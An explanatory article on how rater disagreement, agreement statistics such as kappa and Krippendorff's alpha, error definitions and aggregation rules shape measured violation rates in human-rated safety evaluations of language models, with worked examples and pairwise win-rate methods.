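# Rater disagreement and measured error rates in human-judged safety evaluations of language models

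## What a human-rated safety evaluation measures

In a human-rated safety evaluation, people read the outputs of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and judge whether they are safe. Developers run these tests when deciding whether a model is ready for release, and outside researchers run them to compare models. The result is usually a single percentage, such as 2% of outputs judged unsafe. Raters often disagree about which outputs are unsafe, so the percentage depends on the raters, their instructions and the rule for combining their votes, as well as on the model.

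### From prompts to a percentage

The evaluator begins with a set of prompts, the messages or tasks that the model has to answer, and the measured error rate applies only to those prompts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes tests of how ChatGPT handles signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking and emotional dependence. The company chose conversations because they were likely to draw out bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

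The model then answers. A response is one output together with the prompt that produced it. A chatbot's output is a piece of text. The output of an agent, a model that acts through software, may be a tap on a phone screen or a long log of commands.

Raters, the people who judge the responses, follow written instructions, and small details in those instructions can matter a lot. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, asked three people with AI research experience to check 200 logs of coding agents for four kinds of misbehaviour. For one kind, wasteful use of computing resources, the instructions gave examples, such as repeating the same failing command without a new strategy. They also told raters to mark ambiguous cases as no violation, which lowers the number of violations counted.

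A rater flags a response when they judge that it is unsafe or violates the policy. Several raters who judge the same response form a panel, and an aggregation rule combines their votes into one result. Do and colleagues used the majority vote of three raters. An evaluator could also average the votes, or count a response as soon as one person flags it. The violation rate is the share of responses that count as errors.

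Raters may label a single response safe or unsafe, or they may compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the safer one, which is called a pairwise preference. Labels produce a violation rate, the share of responses labeled unsafe. Pairwise preferences produce a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's response was picked as safer. A model could win every comparison even if all its responses were unsafe. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, describes ratings and pairwise choices as capturing related but distinct judgments.

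Two models can also be compared by their rates of undesired responses, without the pairwise format. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI, which reported that its newer model, GPT-5, gave 39–52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o.

### Flag probability

A response's flag probability, p, is the share of people in a chosen population who would flag the response if they all saw it. The population might be all adult users in a country or all licensed psychiatrists. This share is also the chance that a rater drawn at random from the population flags the response.

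Suppose 55% of the rater population would flag one response as unsafe (p = 0.55) and 95% would flag another (p = 0.95). Under a majority rule, both get the label "unsafe" and add the same amount to the violation rate. But two randomly drawn raters would agree about the second response 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) and about the first only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), close to the 50% expected if each rater flipped a coin.

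Researchers disagree about whether to keep or discard differences between raters' labels. Early methods assumed one correct label per item and treated dissenting votes as noise. Xu and Jurgens trace a shift towards treating the split itself as information, with systems that predict the whole spread of labels a population would give. They object to majority voting because true experts can be in the minority on a hard task, and an ambiguous item may have several valid readings. Their survey also cites some support for the older view. In one study, annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks, so some of any split probably comes from people failing to repeat their own answers.

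Evaluators can't observe p, the probability that a rater votes "unsafe" on an item. They see only a handful of votes. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings, collected ten ratings for each item in its human check, which is a lot for this field but still not many for a close call. If p is 0.55 and the raters vote independently, about 26% of ten-person panels will have a majority for "safe".

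### Four ways to measure agreement

With p out of reach, evaluators usually report how often their raters agree. Four statistics are common.

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which two raters give the same verdict. It does not correct for matches that occur by chance, and it counts a match on an obviously harmless response the same as a match on a dangerous one.

Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts the agreement between two raters for chance. It is defined as κ = (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if the raters labeled independently, each at their own overall flag rate. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

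Krippendorff's alpha is defined as α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. The expected disagreement is the amount expected by chance, calculated from all raters' pooled labels, so alpha assumes that the raters are interchangeable.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is meant for numerical scores, such as a harm rating from 1 to 5. It splits the variation in scores into a part due to the responses, a part due to some raters being harsher than others, and a remainder. The ordinary "absolute agreement" ICC is the responses' share of the total. A "consistency" ICC leaves the harshness part out of that total. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out a version that assumes the raters are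 a random draw from a larger population. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) recommend computing both the absolute agreement and consistency ICCs, because a higher consistency ICC is a sign of systematic bias between raters.

### A worked example with rare flags

Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 1,000 responses. Both flag the same 5. Ana alone flags another 15, Ben alone flags a different 15, and neither flags the remaining 965.

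They agree on 970 responses, or 97%. Each flags 20 responses, or 2%. Two people who each flagged 2% at random would both flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the responses and both pass 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, which makes chance agreement 0.9608. So

κ = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0092 / 0.0392 ≈ 0.23.

Krippendorff's alpha and the ICC give practically the same value on these votes. The gap between 97% and 0.23 arises because flags are rare. Nearly all the agreement comes from the large pile of responses that neither rater found worrying. On the flags themselves Ana and Ben do badly: of the 20 responses that Ana flags, Ben flags only 5. (That is still well above luck, which would produce an average overlap of 0.4 responses.)

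The same thing happens with real data. When Do and colleagues compared automated judges with their human labels, κ was slightly below zero for some rare misbehaviours even though raw agreement was high, which they attributed largely to rarity. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study of medical records, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one checklist item, but Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but handles more than two raters, was 0.027.

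Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which uses a chance term that shrinks when one label dominates. For Ana and Ben, it comes to 0.97. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed whether points in human-written peer reviews were correct. The paper reports 84.7% agreement, a κ of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81 for the same judgments.

AC1 and κ are both correct, but they measure different things. AC1 comes closer to measuring whether another rater would repeat a typical label, while κ comes closer to measuring whether another rater would pick out the same violations. A safety evaluation is meant to find violations, so a high AC1 is not very reassuring. Publishing the four counts behind these statistics is better than publishing either one, because readers can compute whatever they want from the counts.

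### Why agreement does not give the error in a violation rate

The sets of votes below show why κ can't be converted into a margin of error for the violation rate. Ana and Ben agree on 97% of 1,000 responses in every row.

| Both flag | Only Ana | Only Ben | Neither | κ | Ana's rate | Ben's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 965 | 0.23 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 965 | 0.24 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
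| 485 | 15 | 15 | 485 | 0.94 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In the top row, the raters disagree about which responses are unsafe but flag the same number. In the middle row, κ is slightly higher, yet Ana's violation rate is seven times Ben's. This difference is barely visible even in the comparison that Liljequist and colleagues recommend, where the consistency ICC is 0.249 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.244. Anyone auditing an evaluation with rare flags should look directly at each rater's flag rate.

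Raters can also make the same mistakes, which agreement statistics don't detect. Suppose 30 of the 965 responses that neither Ana nor Ben flagged violate the policy, and both missed them because the instructions were vague. The counts and agreement statistics are the same as if those 30 responses complied, but the evaluation has missed violations that would add three percentage points to the measured rate.

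Catching errors of this sort requires a reference label, a verdict that the evaluator treats as correct. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) produced such labels for a test of whether AI coding systems had met a list of requirements, not a test of safety. Pairs of their three experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of judgments. The experts then debated the cases until they reached a consensus, which took an estimated 28.5 hours on top of the 58 they had already spent. The team used that consensus to approximate each expert's individual errors, though they concede that some errors probably remained after the debate.

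### How much raters agree at present

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies smartphone-operating agents at moments when their next action could be unsafe. In one case, the user has asked for a song download, and the screen shows a page that requires a paid subscription. The agent can take the safe action (ask the user), take the unsafe one (subscribe), or fail to do anything useful.

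Two experts sorted 200 outputs from eight models into those three categories. Neither expert could see which model had produced an output, how the automated scorer had marked it, or what the other expert thought. Complete pairs of labels exist for 198 outputs:

| Outputs | Number | Agreement | κ (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 (0.685–0.866) |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 (0.570–0.910) |

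So two careful people using the same protocol disagreed on about one output in seven. κ is much closer to the raw agreement here than it was for Ana and Ben. No single label dominated the representative outputs, so chance agreement was only about 0.37, calculated from the published figures.

The borderline outputs came out barely worse, which is a little surprising. There were only 40 of them, so the interval is wide, and they could easily be much harder to judge than they appear here.

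The experts' agreement also holds only for one definition of "unsafe". Tang and colleagues rescored 200 stored outputs from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under a different protocol for what the agent may do without asking. The share scored as unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34.0%.

In other studies, how often raters agree varies with the question. The clinicians who judged mental-health responses for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators checking responses for a specific rubric violation agreed 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76).

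Agreement can vary just as much within one study. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports κ between 0.74 and 0.82 on a yes-or-no label for explicit refusals, and between 0.16 and 0.50 on a five-point scale. Some of that drop may come from the scale alone, since unweighted κ counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a full disagreement.

### The decisions in order

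Anyone who runs or audits a human-rated safety evaluation has to answer roughly these questions, and the earlier answers constrain the later ones.

1. What counts as an error: breaking a written policy, seeming unsafe to the raters, or being less safe than some other response?
2. Should raters label one response at a time or choose between two?
3. Whose ratings count, and what population does the panel stand for?
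4. When raters disagree, is the cause an ambiguous response, unclear instructions, a real difference in values or a slip?
5. Which aggregation rule turns the votes into a violation rate? (For Ana and Ben's original votes, the answer can be anything from 0.5% to 3.5%.)
6. If true violations are rare, how much of the reported rate consists of raters' mistakes?
7. How many responses does the evaluation need, and how many raters for each?
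8. Can an automated judge take over some of the rating, and what would show that it is good enough?
9. What claim about the model can the final number support?

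## Deciding what counts as an error

Two evaluators can collect the same votes on the same responses and still report different violation rates because they define "unsafe" differently. Most evaluators use one of four definitions, three of which rely on the flag probability p.

- Standard definition: a response is an error if it breaks a standard that has a right answer. Raters may perceive that answer badly, but their votes don't change it.
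- Majority definition: a response is an error if most of a stated population would flag it (p > 0.5).
- Graded definition: error comes in degrees. A response that 30% of the population would flag counts as 0.3 of an error, and the violation rate is the average of p over all responses.
- Threshold definition: a response is an error if at least a stated fraction τ of the population would flag it (p ≥ τ). A cautious evaluator might set τ at 0.25 or 0.1. In a stricter variant, a response is an error if any member of an affected group would flag it.

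The majority definition is the threshold definition with the cutoff at one half. It has its own entry because evaluators often adopt it without noticing that they have picked a cutoff.

### Three hard cases

The definitions give the same result for most responses because nearly all raters agree on whether to flag them. For example, they flag instructions for poisoning a neighbour but not a pancake recipe. These three responses are harder to classify.

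A user says they are locked out of their home, and the chatbot explains how to pick a simple lock. Forty percent of raters flag the response.

A chatbot tells an arthritis patient to take methotrexate every day. The normal schedule is once a week, and daily use can kill. Of ten raters, only the one pharmacist notices the dosing error.

Suppose a response contains a coded insult, a phrase that most people read as harmless but its targets recognise as an insult. If the targeted group makes up 5% of the population, and 80% of its members and 4% of everyone else would flag the phrase, then the share of the population that would flag it is p = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.078.

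| Definition | The lock | The dose | The coded insult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Depends on the policy | Error | Error, if the policy covers coded insults |
| Majority | Not an error | Not an error | Not an error |
| Graded | 0.40 of an error | 0.10 of an error | 0.08 of an error |
| Threshold, τ = 0.25 | Error | Not an error | Not an error |
| Any member of an affected group | No clear affected group | Error only if some patient notices | Error |

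All three responses pass under the majority definition, including one that could kill somebody. The graded definition at least registers them, but it ranks the lock as four times worse than the dose. (Even 0.10 is generous for the dose. Pharmacists are much rarer than one adult in ten, so most panels drawn from the public would not include one.)

### Errors that have a right answer

The dose is the clearest case for the standard definition. Whether methotrexate is safe to take daily is a medical fact, and a nine-to-one vote doesn't change it. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) uses a definition of this kind. Fifteen physicians judged chatbot answers, which counted as "unsafe" if any part could harm a patient who acted on it. One example was a recommendation to take antibiotics for a viral illness.

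A natural response to the dose problem is to hire more raters. Jury theorems, which Dietrich and Spiekermann review in *Jury Theorems*, give this idea mathematical support. Condorcet's original version, from 1785, assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters err independently. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty.

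Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that these conditions almost never hold together. People who look at the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake. An analyst can restore independence by considering one specific problem at a time, with its evidence held fixed, but voters are right less than half the time on some specific problems, and on those a larger group is more likely to be wrong. If each rater has a 10% chance of spotting the wrong dose, a majority of three catches it 2.8% of the time and a majority of five catches it 0.9% of the time. Averaged over many problems, larger groups can still do better if easy problems outnumber equally hard ones, but they would still miss the arthritis patient's wrong dose more often.

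Some evidence suggests that lay raters are this weak at judging medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 96 online participants a mix of answers and asked whether each was valid. Participants accepted 95% of the AI answers that physicians had rated as highly accurate and 87% of those rated as less accurate, but only 81% of answers written by doctors. The AI answers came from GPT-3, a model from 2020, so the study doesn't show how often current chatbots err. Its finding about readers is probably less dated, since newer models write at least as fluently.

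*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to keep people with specialised knowledge from being outvoted. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose nine raters pass the dose and predict that 2% of people will flag it, while the pharmacist flags it and predicts 15%. The average prediction is 3.3% and the actual share is 10%, so the method selects "unsafe". According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority voting across tests that included diagnoses by dermatologists.

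With ten raters, the method can't distinguish a pharmacist correctly flagging an unsafe response from a rater flagging a harmless one by accident. In both cases, 10% of raters flag the response when the predicted share was 2%, so the method would call both unsafe. Asking a pharmacist directly is simpler and gives the evaluator a reference label.

### What a written policy can settle

No expert can settle the lock case the way a pharmacist can settle a question about medication. An evaluator could still define a right answer by writing a rule, such as "explaining how to open a lock is allowed unless the user states a criminal purpose". Under that rule the response is acceptable, and the 40% of raters who flagged it were applying rules of their own.

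*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views, as in a survey. The paper recommends openly choosing one of the two, because labels collected without a choice neither describe what people believe nor apply any one belief consistently.

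They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 annotators, split at random into three groups of 20.

| Question to annotators | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

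Detailed guidelines changed annotators' judgments substantially. A short definition had no measurable effect, and annotators who had only that seem to have relied on their personal views. If an evaluator gives raters only a one-line policy, the reported "policy violations" therefore probably reflect the raters' own opinions.

Detailed policies don't settle every case either. Röttger and colleagues point out that guidelines always have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Raters for the safety benchmark *BabelSafe* saw the relevant safety rule with each item, but individual raters matched the benchmark's label only 81.6% of the time. Careless mistakes can't explain most of these mismatches, because the majority of ten raters matched the label on only 82.7% of the responses (with ties counted as mismatches).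 However, a language model produced the labels, so the raters may have been right in some of these cases.

People can also consistently apply a policy that measures the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how UCLA researchers classified television violence with rules that produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would accept that grouping. Kraus and Kroll conclude that for concepts people recognise more easily than they can define, evaluators should rely on people's ordinary understanding and expect some disagreement.

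Whoever writes the policy must decide whether lock-picking advice is acceptable, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can leave out the views of marginalised people. A vote doesn't solve this problem. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral questions with the contest in which a crowd guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess came close to the ox's actual weight, but there is no comparable true value for an average of moral opinions to approach. The paper gives the example of places in Europe where a majority holds anti-Roma views. A written policy has one advantage over a vote, which is that people can read it and object to a particular sentence.

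The wording of the question also matters. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union asks for a preference, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" looks more like a question with a correct answer. "Would you be comfortable with this response?" and "Does this response break rule 4?" differ in the same way, so an evaluator who asks only the first cannot use the answers to report how often the model broke rule 4.

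### Objectivity and equanimity

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, by Resnick, Kong and colleagues, offers the most complete framework for choosing among these definitions. It covers classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to items, such as a filter that marks online comments as acceptable or not. Developers usually score a classifier by how often it matches a panel's majority vote. Resnick and colleagues argue that this is justified only if two properties hold, and that even then it comes without guarantees.

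A labelling task is objective if each item has a correct label regardless of what people think. Whether a patient has a tumour is objective in this sense, but whether a joke is funny is not. Many tasks can be seen either way. Suppose 90% of raters say that one forum post breaks the community's standards, and 60% say that another does. Someone who considers the task objective would say that both posts may well break the standards and that the violation is easier to see in the first. Someone who considers it subjective would say that the first post is more of a violation.

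Equanimity holds if a mistake does the same harm whether the item was obvious or borderline. A missed tumour harms a patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see. But equanimity may fail for the hospital, which could face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have caught.

These properties lead to two models of what a score should estimate, which the paper calls utility.

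In the objective utility model, utility is the classifier's score against the correct labels. Raters' opinions matter only as clues to those labels.

In the subjective utility model, a classifier's utility is its expected score against a randomly drawn rater for each item. The rationale is utilitarian, in that people with different judgments get different value from the same decision, and the overall value is the average across the population.

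The decision tree then runs as follows.

| Is there a correct label? | Is every mistake equally harmful, obvious or not? | Are correct labels available? | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Any answer | None exist | Score against each rater separately and average the scores |
| Yes | No | Any answer | The same, as a practical choice |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Score against the correct labels |
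| Yes | Yes | No | No justified method |

The second row is somewhat suspect in safety work. Resnick and colleagues have in mind cases where obvious mistakes are worse, and averaging over raters gives those mistakes more weight. With the methotrexate answer, the less obvious mistake is worse. A patient would probably notice and ignore an absurd dose, while a plausible one goes unnoticed until it does damage. Equanimity fails here too, but averaging over raters gives the least weight to the most dangerous errors. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that other utility functions are possible and defend this one partly because individual votes are enough to measure it. That isn't a good enough reason when the danger is hidden, and the evaluator should get expert labels.

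### Why one random rater is enough for the graded definition

Resnick and colleagues score classifiers, and a chatbot can be treated as a classifier that labels every response it sends to a user "acceptable". A randomly drawn rater disagrees with the label on response i with probability pᵢ, that response's flag probability. The model's expected disagreement with raters is therefore the average of pᵢ over all responses, which is the violation rate under the graded definition.

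A graded violation rate of 3% means that a random person who reads a random response from the test has a 3% chance of flagging it. If raters judge only safety, a model that refuses every request can score close to zero, so the evaluator needs a separate measure of needless refusals.

Estimating the rate takes only one rater per response. Let Fᵢ be 1 if the rater who sees response i flags it, and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator draws that rater at random from the population, Fᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ, so its expected value is pᵢ. The measured violation rate is the average of all the F's, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values:

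E[(F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n] = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The right-hand side is the graded violation rate, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it can miss in either direction but doesn't tend to come out too high or too low. For example, if three responses have flag probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.02, one vote on each gives a rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and over many repetitions these rates average 0.44, the mean of the three probabilities. The proof doesn't assume that the votes are independent, so one person can rate fifty responses without introducing bias. Extra raters make the estimate vary less, as long as the evaluator averages their votes instead of merging them into one verdict.

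Resnick and colleagues prove the same thing for classifier scores in general. Their proof is short because they define subjective utility as the expected score against a random rater, so the result depends mostly on accepting that definition.

Their counterexample shows how scoring against a majority vote can overstate a classifier's performance. Every item has a 60% chance of being labeled "positive" by a random rater, and the classifier always answers "positive". Its true subjective utility is 0.6, but its expected score is 0.648 against the majority vote of three raters and about 0.98 against that of 101 raters. The score approaches 1 as the panel grows. If "positive" means "acceptable", then two in five people object to each response, yet the majority vote of a large enough panel gives a violation rate of almost zero.

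The counterexample shows that a majority panel can't be used to estimate how often people object, so an evaluator who wants the graded definition shouldn't take a majority. It doesn't prove that majority votes are wrong. Under the majority definition, these responses are all acceptable, so the correct violation rate is zero and the three-person panel's rate of about 35% is misleading. An evaluator who wants that definition needs panels large enough to find the majority.

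The unbiasedness result requires that raters come from the population the evaluator cares about and that each vote reflect what the rater thinks. Resnick and colleagues concede that a rater who clicks the wrong button breaks the second condition. When violations are rare, accidental votes for a violation can outnumber genuine ones even if raters seldom misclick, and the evaluator then has to correct for them.

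The graded definition also measures only how many people object, not how strongly. A mild insult that everyone flags has p = 1, while a bomb recipe that only chemists recognise has a p close to zero. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments of strength by having 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People disagreed more about prompts in the middle-to-high harm range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. These ratings support the paper's argument against sorting everything into harmful and harmless. But an average harm rating of 40 and a 40% flag share are different quantities, so an evaluator who cares about severity has to ask raters about it separately.

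### A right answer that nobody has

In the last row of the decision tree, each item has a correct label, every mistake does equal harm, and the correct labels are unavailable. Resnick and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no fixed panel size guarantees the score that the correct labels would give. A perfect classifier is a counterexample. Its true score is 1, but its measured score falls below 1 because raters who sometimes err will sometimes outvote those who chose the correct label.

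The error can be large. In one of the paper's simulated scenarios, half the items are truly positive, raters mislabel 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones, and the classifier is right 99% of the time. Its expected score is 74% against a single rater and 88% against the majority vote of five raters. Larger panels don't always help, however. The paper also includes constructed cases in which a three-person panel ranks two classifiers in the wrong order and a single rater ranks them correctly.

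Even if we know how often raters are wrong, we can't work out a classifier's accuracy from its agreement with them alone. Suppose raters' labels are correct on 90% of items. A perfect classifier would match them 90% of the time, but so would one that is right on only 80% of items, if it made all of the raters' mistakes and an equal number of its own. Raters can also overlook a chatbot's errors if it learned from text by people who share their misconceptions, since it may make the same mistakes they do.

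Resnick and colleagues consider this setting uncommon because objective facts usually come out eventually, as when a biopsy confirms a tumour or an investigation confirms fraud. It may be more common in safety evaluations than they suggest. For example, whether a set of instructions for making a nerve agent would work is a matter of fact, however many raters recognise that it would, but testing the instructions by following them would be too dangerous. Expert judgment is the best substitute available, and the evaluator should say plainly that it is a substitute. Where the truth can be obtained, Resnick and colleagues advise obtaining it, even if only for a sample of items.

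### What happens to minorities

Critics of averaging usually object that it gives a minority no veto. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain the coded insult, and four in five members of the targeted group would flag each one. Together, these responses would add only 0.078 percentage points to the graded violation rate, which a developer with a release limit of 2% would hardly notice.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a related problem, in which a system averages the preferences of a majority group and a minority group about what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash, then acts on the average. Even when everyone reports their preferences honestly, the minority prevails in less than its proportional share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views move apart. Averaging raters' flags has a milder effect,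 because each person's flag keeps its full weight in the violation rate. The result applies more strongly once somebody turns the average into a single decision.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) gives two good reasons to count the judgments of an insult's targets more heavily than an average does. The targeted group bears the harm, and its members are likely to know most about it. The second reason makes the coded insult similar to the methotrexate answer, because the group's members, like the pharmacist, are likely to know things that other raters don't. In *STAR* (2024), a project that tested language models with hostile prompts, raters from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rules on hate speech or stereotypes in 45% of dialogues, compared with 30% for other raters.

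Belonging to a targeted group doesn't guarantee that a rater will recognise hate aimed at it, though. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 300 dogwhistles, expressions that seem innocent to a broad audience but have a second, often hateful meaning for a narrow in-group. That in-group is often the people who share the hostility, so some targets won't recognise the phrase either. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports only a mild tendency, absent in some groups, for people to see more hate in posts aimed at their own group. Outsiders can also overestimate toxicity. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), they rated content about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic.

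Members of the same group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, criticises comparisons between insiders and outsiders for treating all insiders as thinking alike. Disagreement among insiders is a serious problem for the "any member" variant of the threshold definition. In a group of a million people, somebody will object to almost anything, so nearly every response is an error if the variant is applied literally. In practice, the result depends on how many people the evaluator asks. If 2% of a group would flag a response, a panel of five members has a 10% chance of at least one flag, and a panel of fifty has a 64% chance.

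The results of such rules also depend on who is in the pool. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares reviewers drawn to match Reddit's users with a nationally representative pool. The Reddit-like pool gave women less protection from toxic posts, and the shortfall was about twice as large when any one of five reviewers could remove a post as when a majority of three decided.

A better version of the veto applies the threshold inside the group, so that a response counts as an error if at least, say, 25% of the group would flag it. The coded insult meets this threshold because 80% of the group would flag it, while one person's unusual objection does not. The evaluator can report this figure next to the overall average. This is compatible with Resnick and colleagues' recommendation of separate scores for subgroups whose judgments differ systematically. The drawback is that someone has to decide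 which groups get their own threshold, and that decision can't be derived from the votes.

### Release decisions need a yes or no

A developer must either release a model or not, but that doesn't require forcing every response into "safe" or "unsafe", because the decision is about the model as a whole. The developer can instead set a limit on the average, such as "release only if the graded violation rate is below 2%". Resnick and colleagues note that cutoffs of this kind have a direct interpretation in the subjective utility model. Their example is a company that decides not to moderate comments at all unless the best available process agrees with individual raters at least 80% of the time.

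Sometimes each response needs a yes or no, for instance when a filter has to block or allow it. The evaluator can still apply the cutoff after collecting the votes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by counting an item as positive if a randomly drawn rater would choose the positive label with probability of at least τ, which the paper calls "a policy determination". Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, uses a cutoff of 0.5, though other cutoffs could be applied to the same votes.

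Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses. Twenty have a flag probability of 0.9, another 100 have a probability of 0.4, like the lock example, and nobody would flag the rest. The violation rate is 2% with a cutoff of 0.5, 12% with a cutoff of 0.25, and 5.8% under the graded definition. An evaluator who keeps the individual votes can estimate all three rates and debate the cutoff later.

An evaluator who keeps only final labels can't tell close cases from clear ones. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists examples from BeaverTails and WildGuard, two safety datasets, on which AI annotators split almost exactly in half. Some of these are labeled simply "Unsafe", which gives no indication of the split.

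Setting the cutoff late also has a drawback: it requires a decent estimate of p for each response, which takes many votes, while the average needs only one vote per response. With a cutoff of 0.25 and five raters, a response counts as an error if two or more raters flag it. A response with a p of 0.2 should pass, but it will be counted as an error 26% of the time.

A developer who sees the votes before setting the cutoff can also choose one that lets its model pass. For the 1,000 responses above, the violation rate is within a 2% limit at a cutoff of 0.5 but far above it at 0.25. The developer should therefore commit to a cutoff before anyone computes the model's results, or publish the violation rate at every cutoff.

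## Asking for a label or for a choice between two responses

The violation rates in the previous section all require raters to label single responses. If raters instead pick the safer of two responses, their choices can be used to rank models but not to measure how often each model fails.

### Why a win rate has no zero point

Suppose a rater compares the responses of models A and B to each prompt. When exactly one response is safe, the rater picks it. When both are safe or both are unsafe, the rater tosses a coin. If A violates the policy on a share a of prompts and B on a share b, then

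A's win rate = ½ + (b − a) / 2.

Under these rules, a 70% win rate means B's violation rate is 40 percentage points higher than A's. A might be at 0% and B at 40%, or A at 60% and B at 100%.

Raters often have to choose between two bad responses. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, for which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot and then marked the more harmful of two responses. The auditors read about 4,200 of the responses that counted as less harmful and judged 43.7% of them to be harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 11.8% were acceptable. The dataset dates from 2022 and current models would do far better, but win rates alone would not show that.

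A tie also doesn't show whether either response is safe. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote chatbots' answers to sensitive prompts to make them more helpful. An automated judge called the old and new answers equally harmless in over 90% of comparisons for every model. They acknowledge this limitation, so they also tested single responses. After training on such rewritten answers, one model complied with 0.25% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection, and another complied with 38.8%.

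A win rate also depends on what raters think they are choosing. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 clinicians make 26,804 choices between medical answers and score each answer for harmlessness. The model that clinicians preferred most got a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, the worst rate in the paper's table. The second least preferred model failed in 6.8%. The models didn't all face the same cases, so these rates aren't a fair safety ranking. The mismatch between preference and harmlessness is probably also due in large part to the clinicians picking the better answer, not the safer one.

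Comparisons have the advantage of cancelling out rater severity, a rater's stable tendency to judge more or less harshly than others. A harsh rater and a lenient one may disagree about whether two responses are unsafe but still agree on which is worse. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. When they compared images in pairs instead, their rankings were closer to the group's consensus (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for scores). Severity can still affect how often raters declare ties, though. Some annotators never declared a tie, and others did in up to a quarter of pairs.

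### The Bradley–Terry model

With more than two models, evaluators usually convert the votes into a score for each. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, in which the chance that A beats B depends on their scores s:

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

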